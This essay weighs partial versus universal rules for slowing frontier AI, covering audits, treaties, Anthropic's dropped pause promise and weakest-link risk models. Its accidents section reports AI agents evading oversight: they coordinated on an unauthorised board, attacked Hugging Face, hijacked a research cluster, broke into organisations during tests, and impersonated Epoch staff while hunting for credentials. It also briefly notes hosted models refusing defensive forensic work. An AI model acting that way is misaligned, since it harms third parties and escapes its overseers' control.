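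Dickens values weak rules mainly for what they make possible later. A government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who is able to build the most advanced systems, and monitoring would help it find out. Reports and whistleblowers could also make it harder to miss a "warning shot", an alarming event that falls short of catastrophe and persuades governments to act. In July 2026, a month after he wrote this, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Axios counts that disclosure among the events that built support for a slowdown. This is some evidence for his argument about warning shots, although growing support is still a long way from a ban.

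He nevertheless rates strong rules "a lot better". An AI capable of killing everyone would probably be capable of deceiving its testers, so mandatory tests have only a small chance of catching such a system in time. A rule forcing developers to shut down models that failed would be much stronger than anything legislators have passed. He also thinks there may not be much time, so he is reluctant to count on the law tightening gradually. He found the research on whether small steps lead to larger ones inconclusive, and he admits that his arguments for concentrating on strong rules are far from definitive.

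### Audits that could stop a model

A developer could comply with California's disclosure law and still release a model that its own safety staff considered dangerous. People who want mandatory audits would give an independent body the power to block such a release.

Carlsmith thinks a company that may be putting every human life at risk should have to present a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that its system is safe. The safety case should be at least as thorough as what governments require for nuclear power or commercial flight. The company could not legally go ahead until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards. Illinois's yearly audits are much weaker if they only check a company's practices after the fact.

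If a country made audits mandatory, no developer there could gain a competitive advantage by skipping them. Each would also have a commercial reason to fund safety research, because better evidence of safety would get its models approved sooner. A national government could start without a treaty. Other countries could later adopt compatible standards and recognise one another's certificates, much as they do for aircraft.

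But an audit before release can come too late. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. An auditor waiting to approve its release would not have prevented the attack. Brandon Houghton, who works at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on the employees' statement that if rules apply only to public models, companies may keep their most advanced capabilities in private systems that no independent body can examine.

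Auditing models before training or internal use would close much of this gap, but an audit before training would have to judge a system that did not exist yet. Auditors would also need tests that the model couldn't distinguish from ordinary use. An American audit requirement would not cover every Chinese developer, so many supporters of a common rule also want an international agreement.

### How many countries would have to join

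Scher and colleagues write that an effective halt "must extend to all countries", but their treaty would not need every country's consent. It could start with just the United States and China, which would form its executive council, each with a veto, and bring in as many other states as possible. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, if these failed, take other steps to disrupt its work.

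The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside their treaty as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so their treaty would fail even if it matched the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record.

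Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. But a limit on computing power gets weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below the limit in a little over four years, and many more people could afford to train it. They therefore also want to ban some AI research, which is much more intrusive than limiting the size of data centres.

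Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a larger founding group of NATO countries and China, and accepts that some weaker states may stay out. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this on the case of an outsider that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave the agreement before the outsider finished. The right to withdraw makes joining less risky, but it also means one determined outsider could restart the race.

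Even some supporters of pacing would begin with fewer countries. Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and signed the employees' statement, said the United States and China seem like all you would need at first. This is close to MIRI's starting point, though Ball does not share MIRI's view that a halt is already necessary.

### Insufficient is not the same as useless

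Someone who believes that partial measures can't prevent a catastrophe need not oppose them. In September 2026, the sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe from the race to build highly capable AI. They did not disown their own laws. They asked the frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent verification, and said that this would not replace government action.

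Scher and colleagues also want to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, because they see no political will yet for the full treaty. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the employees' statement was "softpedaling" the danger, but he welcomed it as progress. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable partly because societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. To be consistent, they should also accept that a rule imposing little burden would be well worth having even if it only reduced the chance from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

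The better reason to reject a weak measure is that it gets in the way of a stronger one. Dickens takes this objection seriously because a campaigner who works on a transparency bill has less time for a treaty, and politicians may feel they have already dealt with AI. But he points out that publicly supporting California's law or the RAISE Act did not take support away from a stronger bill, because none was competing with them. Salib finds it puzzling that writers who say they want targeted rules against AI disasters so often oppose the bills that would create them. Opposing such a bill makes sense if its defeat would lead to a better one, but not if it would leave the developers without a rule.

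Some campaigners for a halt think partial measures are worse than nothing. They argue that voluntary safety policies make continued racing look responsible and let companies present themselves as the reasonable middle ground between a halt and no rules.

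## The case that restraint by some does harm

Partial restraint can also do harm by slowing the wrong developers. If only careful companies hold back, careless ones may build the most powerful models, and if only one country holds back, its rival may take the lead. Many people who make these arguments would accept limits that applied to everyone. Other critics say safety rules mainly protect the largest companies from competition.

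### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

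Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. It wrote in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer contribute much to making it safe. Anthropic acted in anticipation of this situation, which it admitted "has not yet arisen".

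The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. It has promised no delay in a close race where even one competitor cannot make the argument. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it later delayed a training run on its own.

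The burden of acting alone was a large part of the reasoning. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons "unilaterally and at reasonable costs", but that the next levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security that could stop top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

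A promise to pause can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a model dangerous would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to do so. This is a serious objection to promises a company makes alone, because the company usually decides for itself whether the condition for pausing has been met.

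The old promise had an exception. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little risk. But Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them.

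Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz credits the company with admitting the change before it had to break the promise in practice. His larger worry is that a company that endorses the logic of racing makes others less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and makes later agreements harder because its partners have less reason to believe it.

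Williams and Freund share some of this concern. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's, and some may now use its retreat as an excuse to weaken theirs. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei partly did this later in the year by proposing binding rules.

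### When a solo pause would raise the risk

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The AI safety researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to a multilateral agreement, but that by 2026 racing was the better choice, even for most people's safety.

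Whether a solo pause does harm depends heavily on how much safer the pausing company is than its rivals. Suppose, as another made-up example, that four developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident each year and a more careful fifth has a half per cent chance. The chance of at least one accident is about 8.2 per cent. If the careful developer stops, it falls to 7.8 per cent, provided the others don't change. But if losing the careful developer's research and example raised each rival's chance from 2 per cent to a little over 2.1 per cent, the pause would make an accident more likely.

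Now suppose the fifth developer is no more careful than the rest. Its pause removes a 2 per cent risk, and each rival's risk would have to rise to about 2.5 per cent to cancel the benefit. The argument for staying in the race is therefore much stronger for a company that really is unusually safe, but nearly every developer can persuade itself that it is.

The effect on rivals is also uncertain. A company that pauses training keeps its staff and its existing models, at least for a while. It probably loses influence gradually, so a pause of several weeks is much less likely to backfire than one of several years.

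Well before the policy changed, Karnofsky wrote in a piece quoted in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that incomplete enforcement "could end up disadvantaging responsible actors". He proposed an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if an uncommitted rival came close to building more capable models. Such a clause protects the careful company from falling behind, but it also means that one determined rival can release everyone else from their promises.

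### Bessent's argument about China

Governments fear losing to a rival state. Axios reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was speaking at a Breitbart News event in Washington, where he also said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. In his view, even America's large defence budget would not protect it if China won.

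If AI does decide military power, the argument is strong. A company that falls behind loses customers and influence, but a country may be unable to defend itself and might never get a chance to correct the mistake.

Bessent's other remarks suggest that the United States has a little more room for restraint than this. In May he said that it could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). A country, like a company, can give up some of its lead to work on safety, although the American lead may be only several months.

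Bessent also told a congressional committee in September that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. If Chinese companies depend heavily on it, slower American progress would leave them less to copy. They could still catch up during an American pause, but they would need to make their own advances to pull ahead. Bessent's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a long American pause than to a short delay.

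Supporters of a pause often reply that they never asked for a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable agreement with China and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI as saying that China would have to sign the treaty too. This is a fair defense of a rule that binds every major developer, but it doesn't defend restraint by only some of them, since Alexander's supporter agrees that a unilateral pause wouldn't work.

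Another reply is that American companies mostly race one another. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced on the day Bessent spoke that he was leaving Anthropic, described a race between OpenAI and Anthropic and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". If Dickens is right that the pressure to cut corners is mostly domestic, a rule for American developers alone would relieve much of it, and companies have a weaker case for blaming China for their haste. But this only partly answers Bessent, who is worried about where the United States would stand after a slowdown. That depends on what Chinese developers do in the meantime, even if no American company is thinking about them.

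### Belrose's warning about laxer places

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Belrose assumed some countries would stay out of any realistic pause. Developers in the countries that joined could secretly train models on computers elsewhere, and the researchers who cared least about safety would join companies abroad. Governments outside the pause would encourage investment to get ahead while they could. As they caught up, the countries inside would face pressure to end the pause abruptly.

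Belrose also argued that during the pause, safety researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving, so developers could train far more powerful models as soon as the pause ended. Belrose expected the computing power a given sum could buy to double every two and a half years, a 16-fold increase over ten years.

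Later proposals address some of these objections. Under Amodei's plan, researchers would still get new models to study. Even a complete halt in 2026 would leave them with models far more capable than GPT-4. The chip problem is also small for short delays. At Belrose's rate, the same money would buy about 15 per cent more computing power after six months, though companies might also use the time to buy more chips.

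MIRI's draft treaty deals with hardware and outsiders more directly, by controlling chips. The essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* said that a global, enforced pause that included some computing hardware could reduce risk significantly, but that a pause in the West alone, without limits on new hardware, would have "more ambiguous" effects.

Belrose would not accept the treaty as a solution, because a global authority strong enough to enforce a pause might become a permanent tyranny. Nobody has refuted the warning that if only some countries pause, AI development could move to laxer ones. Economists have measured how much polluting industry moves in response to climate policy, but there is no comparable measurement for an AI pause, since no government has ordered one.

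### Disclosure, testing and security

Most of these arguments are about slowing down. A company that publishes a risk assessment or tests a model for a few days gives its rivals very little time to catch up. Anthropic's revised policy reflects this difference. The company still promises, whatever its competitors do, to maintain its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons and to publish a report on the models' risks every three to six months.

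Bessent also treats testing AI models as separate from slowing their development. In November he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) shows that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

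Security is a partial exception because the strongest measures are expensive. Anthropic no longer makes a unilateral promise to protect its future models against theft by well-resourced states, and now only recommends that the whole industry do so. But security also helps a company or country keep its lead, so one that fears losing the race has a good reason to pay for it.

### Rules that protect the companies already ahead

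The objection that does apply to disclosure and testing is that rules written by leading companies burden smaller ones. Writing a safety plan, hiring auditors and answering regulators cost a large company a tiny share of its revenue but could cost a start-up a substantial share. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a well-known version of this argument in 2023, when he compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition. Sincere Baptists supported Prohibition, and bootleggers profited from it. In his comparison, the bootleggers are AI executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen's firm also has a financial interest, because it invests in such start-ups.

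Bessent has made the same complaint. He told the congressional committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation," and called for more open models instead.

The argument is probably strongest for open weights. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons show that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights makes catastrophe much more likely. A company that publishes the weights gives up control over how people use them, so it would have to show that the model is safe in anyone's hands. If legislators made the recommendation law, they might effectively ban open release of the most capable models, whether or not Anthropic wanted that. There may be good safety reasons for such a ban, but it would also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

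The usual reply is that existing laws exempt small companies. Salib grants that any compliance burden hurts a start-up more than a large incumbent. But he points out that California's failed SB 1047 had the same $100 million training threshold as the RAISE Act. Very few start-ups have that much to spend, and those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. California's current law applies most of its duties only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

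These thresholds largely address the objection to light-touch rules. They address it less well where the leading companies want permission to limit their own output, or where a rule requires something only a closed model can provide. A threshold high enough to exempt start-ups will also exempt a start-up that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

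## How much danger the developers outside an agreement carry

A start-up below every regulatory threshold, or a company in a country with no AI law, may undo what careful developers achieve or hardly matter, depending on how its risk combines with theirs. People who expect much from partial measures tend to think of additive risks, where each developer contributes part of the total. People who want a rule for every developer tend to think of weakest-link risks, where the least careful developer determines the danger to everyone.

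### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists drew this distinction for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described three ways separate contributions can combine into a shared result. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the city has a single wall whose strength depends on the work of all its builders, its safety depends on their total effort. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best single effort, or "best shot".

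Scott Barrett applied the distinction to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Protecting the ozone layer is a sum, because a cut in emissions helps wherever it happens. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country where the disease survives can spoil the effort. The polio vaccines were best shots, because an American charity paid for the research and the whole world uses the result. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's later book, Anomaly (2009) points out that climate policy can succeed without Monaco, which emits very little, but polio eradication needs every country.

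Much AI safety research is probably a best-shot public good too. If one developer finds and publishes a reliable way to detect deception in models, developers outside the agreement can use it.

In Varian's weakest-link case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person, so everyone ends up at that person's level. A larger group makes this worse because it is more likely to include someone for whom care is a heavy burden. Where efforts add up, as when people build a wall together, Varian finds that more people make the system more reliable. But AI developers differ from wall builders because each new developer adds a new source of accidents.

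Theory predicts the least free riding in weakest-link cases, where anyone who shirks spoils the result for themselves too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people and found that it held. An outsider that understands a weakest-link danger therefore has a selfish reason to be careful. As with Grace's argument about arms races, this incentive doesn't restrain a developer that doesn't believe in the danger.

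### An example with three developers

Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance that all three avoid disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so the total risk is 27.1 per cent. Two of the developers then sign a safety agreement and the third stays out.

| Situation | Risk from each participant | Risk from the outsider | Total risk |
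|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
| The participants halve their risk | 5% | 10% | 18.8% |
| The outsider becomes more reckless in response | 5% | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| A much more dangerous outsider | 5% | 30% | 36.8% |
| The participants halve their risk again | 2.5% | 30% | 33.5% |
| The outsider halves its risk instead | 5% | 15% | 23.3% |

If three developers are equally dangerous, an agreement that halves the risk from each of two of them removes almost a third of the total risk. The outsider would have to become nearly twice as dangerous to cancel that gain. If the outsider's risk is 30 per cent and the participants' is already down to 5 per cent each, halving the participants' risk again achieves much less, and a rise in the outsider's risk to about 33.5 per cent would cancel it. Halving the outsider's risk instead would do four times as much good.

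An agreement that covers two developers out of three can thus cover most of the danger or very little of it. Nobody knows each developer's real share. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk if business continues as usual. The study's definition of catastrophe includes financial losses above $100 billion, a much lower bar than its alternative of a million deaths. The experts also estimated risk by type, so their answers don't show how much of the danger comes from any particular developer.

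In the example, the participants' caution gives the outsider no reason to relax. If each participant has a 10 per cent risk of causing a disaster, every percentage point the outsider cuts from its own risk lowers the total risk by 0.81 points. If each participant's risk falls to 5 per cent, the same cut lowers the total by 0.90 points, because another developer is less likely to cause a disaster anyway. An outsider that becomes more reckless is more likely to be chasing a commercial advantage than responding to the participants' caution.

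The example's weakest assumption is that the risks are independent. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the general formula for the total risk from *n* independent risks of equal size *p*, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and calls it naive. The paper discusses AI systems run by one developer, but its main objection also applies to several developers. People who see one system try to cause a catastrophe and fail will probably guard against the next attempt. If developers tell one another about such failures, the total risk should be lower than the formula implies.

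Developers also use similar methods, so they may all fail for the same reason. Suppose that the difficulty of alignment alone decides whether each of the three fails, and that they all fail in the same 10 per cent of cases. The total risk is then only 10 per cent, because it equals the risk of the least safe developer rather than roughly the sum of all three. But it stays at 10 per cent even if two developers halve their own risk, because the outsider still fails in the same cases as before.

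Much of the disagreement between Amodei and MIRI comes from different views of what would cause a disaster. If disasters come mainly from carelessness, such as badly configured test environments, the risks are fairly independent and each careful developer removes some of the danger. More care by some developers helps much less if the main cause is a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

### Sorting the main dangers

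*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause: people can misuse AI, AI systems can pursue the wrong goals, and wide use of AI can damage society without any single system misbehaving. Sorting by cause is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it doesn't show how many developers an agreement needs to cover. An agent that breaks out of a test and a superintelligence that nobody can stop both have the wrong goals, yet a partial agreement could do far more about the agent.

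| Danger | What its size depends on | What covering only some developers buys |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents during testing | Every developer's accidents, added together | A reduction in the covered developers' share of the accidents |
| Theft of model weights | The worst-guarded model that is good enough for the thief | Little, unless every developer with such a model takes part |
| Misuse of freely downloadable models | The most capable model that anyone can download | Time, until an outsider releases a comparable model |
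| Loss of control over the first system to pass some level of capability | The care of whichever developer gets there first | A great deal if a participant gets there first, and almost nothing if an outsider does |

Most real cases are less clear-cut. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) describes "weaker-link" goods, which lie between a sum and a pure weakest link. Protecting model weights from theft is probably a weaker-link good. A thief who can't get the best model may settle for the second best, but guarding the best one still reduces the harm.

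Outside developers can be useful as well as dangerous when their models are downloadable. After the July attack, Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that hosted models refused some of the work because the material looked like an attack. The staff finished it on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. An outsider's model therefore helped them investigate an American company's accident. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep their own vetted model for work that hosted services refuse, but did not conclude that those services should drop their safeguards.

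The risk of losing control of the first very powerful system needs a different calculation, because it depends only on the developer that wins the race to build it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each competitor chooses a level of safety, and more safety means slower progress. Whether disaster follows depends on the level the winner chose.

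Suppose the risk of disaster is 5 per cent if a participant in a partial agreement wins the race, and 30 per cent if the outsider wins. If the outsider has a one-in-five chance of winning, the overall risk is 10 per cent. The participants can lower it to 8 per cent by halving their own figure. But if their extra care slows them so much that the outsider's chance of winning rises above about 27 per cent, the agreement has increased the danger. A large lead makes this less likely, so it matters how fast outsiders catch up.

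The calculation also assumes that later systems matter little. If a careless developer could still cause a catastrophe after a careful one had won, loss of control would again be a weakest-link risk. Amodei hopes that the winner's system could protect everyone against later ones, which would make loss of control a best-shot risk. There is little evidence for either assumption because no such system exists yet.

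### Helping the weakest link

If a danger is a weakest-link risk, careful developers may do more good by helping careless ones than by improving their own safeguards. Smallpox eradication is the best precedent. Rich countries had eliminated the disease at home but had to keep vaccinating as long as it survived elsewhere. Barrett puts the extra cost of eradication at about $100 million over ten years and the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year, and estimates that the benefits exceeded international aid by 459 to 1. Even so, voluntary contributions were small and the campaign nearly failed.

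AI companies could similarly give developers outside an agreement tested safeguards or help securing their model weights. This would work best for developers that want to be careful but lack the money or skill. The countries where smallpox survived gained a great deal from getting rid of it, whereas an AI developer may have plenty of money and skill and simply prefer to go faster.

Varian's analysis also suggests using legal liability. Where safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, it is enough to make whoever can prevent failure most cheaply pay for the damage. Where it depends on the weakest effort, a court needs to set a standard of care and hold anyone who falls below it liable. Liability only works on developers within the court's reach, which leaves out many of those that worry supporters of a common rule.

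### The accidents of 2026

Testing accidents offer the clearest check on these arguments, because several companies described theirs publicly in 2026. In the most serious, OpenAI's agents had been sharing discoveries on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to independent investigators cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

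OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April. In another case, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular.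 Anthropic wrote that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

One developer's failure led another to look for the same problem, which is roughly the reaction that *Safety Cases* predicts. This also counts in favour of disclosure rules that cover only some developers, because Anthropic did not need an agreement with OpenAI to learn from its report.

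Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cross also cites a separate study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its Mythos 5 model took such actions in one of the institute's tests, though the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

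Another case, in October, involved Google only indirectly. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* describes how the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, for administrators' credentials and confidential test records. They sent Epoch 487 messages in three hours, some of them posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory moved the test to a copy of the site, but some agents got back to the real one. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

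All four developers signed the White House accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies most active in voluntary safety work. Binding rules for the accord's signatories alone would therefore have covered the developer in every company case that Cross counts. They would also have covered Google, but a rule about Google's own tests would not have applied to Trajectory Labs, which designed the October test and has admitted shortcomings in its procedures. This is good evidence against the idea that partial rules are pointless because the danger comes from developers they don't cover.

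These cases don't show that developers outside an agreement are safer. The companies involved have some of the most capable models, test them heavily and sometimes publish what went wrong. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went looking, and the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. A developer that never checks its records could have had the same accidents and still look safe.

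Membership of a voluntary scheme didn't prevent the accidents either. Governing the participants helps only if the rules cover everyday practices such as isolating test environments and reading the logs. Companies paused some work afterwards, but most of the necessary precautions were ordinary ones they could have taken before.

None of the accidents came close to harming everyone, so they provide little evidence about weakest-link risks. People can also exaggerate what AI has already done. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might have caused outages at Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the US aviation authority. Investigators pointed to technical problems such as a software bug and a router installation, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

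The participants' share of the danger may also shrink. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable hacking abilities soon. The company has some interest in presenting its accident as a problem all developers share, but the prediction is plausible. If it is right, better containment at a few American companies would still prevent accidents there, but a growing number of other developers could cause similar ones.

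### Preparing for an outsider's accident

Participants can also limit the damage from accidents they can't prevent. Barrett observes that countries can't rely on one another to stop a bioterrorist attack, so they are likely to spend less on prevention and more on measures such as vaccine stockpiles. By contrast, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies would respond together when prevention fails. He proposes that companies tell one another in advance what they would do if particular warning signs appeared, and set up permanent channels for coordinating.

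Such an arrangement would be useful even if the developer that caused the accident had never joined it. It might also have helped in July, when Hugging Face announced the attack on the 16th but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until the 20th. For most of those four days, the agents were still breaking into OpenAI's internal network.

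## How rivals respond when some developers slow down

When some developers slow down, the others may speed up to take their place, carry on as before or slow down too. Economists have studied a similar choice in climate policy, where one country's restraint benefits every other country, and they generally expect large voluntary agreements to achieve little. AI may be an easier case, because there are only a few frontier developers and a disaster could ruin the company that causes it. In some recent models of AI competition, rivals slow down too, though this depends heavily on what they can see and how much they fear a disaster.

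### Why voluntary agreements stay small

Nobody can force a sovereign country to join a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of such treaties. The first determines the treaty's membership, its terms and the outsiders' behaviour together. In the second, countries interact repeatedly and can punish cheating, but only with punishments they would not later agree to call off. In both models, treaties do little good when many countries share the resource.

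How many countries can cooperate fully depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that three can be too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others. But the problems that large groups can solve tend to be those where cooperation gains little. An analysis published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found that when the gains are large, only a few countries can sustain an agreement, if any can.

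To see why, suppose that each unit of effort benefits every country by 1, and that a country making *x* units bears a cost of *x*²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit, because any further effort would add more to its costs than to its benefits. A coalition of *m* countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each member makes *m* units. If one member leaves, it goes back to one unit, and the others cut their effort to *m* − 1 units each. Countries that never joined make one unit either way, so the table leaves them out.

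| Members | Effort by each | Net gain to a member that stays | Net gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

A country loses by leaving a coalition of two, gains nothing by leaving a coalition of three, and gains by leaving a coalition of four. Larger coalitions require more effort from each member, so a country avoids more effort by dropping out while the others carry on.

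Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reached the same result with a simplified climate model. Stable coalitions had two or three members, regardless of the number of countries or the damage from emissions. Ten identical countries would form five pairs and reach a carbon price one-fifth as high as the efficient price, compared with one-tenth without any agreement.

The problem is milder because there are few frontier developers. With five equal developers in the example above, two pairs and one developer acting alone would make 36 per cent of the best possible effort, compared with 20 per cent if all five acted alone. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports a similar result from a model with two separate agreements, where the second hardly matters when there are many players but makes a noticeable difference when there are few. So safety agreements between two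 or three AI companies may be worth having even if no other company joins.

However, the example leaves out competition. A country that quits a climate agreement mainly avoids the cost of cutting emissions. A developer that quits an agreement to slow down could also win customers from its former partners, so it has a stronger reason to leave.

### Penalties for staying outside

Nordhaus thinks countries could build a much larger coalition by penalising outsiders. The members of his proposed climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 a tonne, and put a uniform tariff of perhaps 2 per cent on all imports from non-members. He estimates that a fairly low tariff would bring in most countries if the agreed price were about $50 a tonne or less.

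The penalty works because it targets trade rather than emissions. If members respond to a cheat by polluting more, they also harm one another, so the threat isn't very believable in a large group. A tariff costs the outsider money and, under Nordhaus's assumptions, leaves the members slightly better off. He estimates that the United States would lose about $10 billion a year as the only country outside the club. Its extra emissions would do about $16 billion of damage to other countries, so the penalty is at least of the same order of magnitude as the harm.

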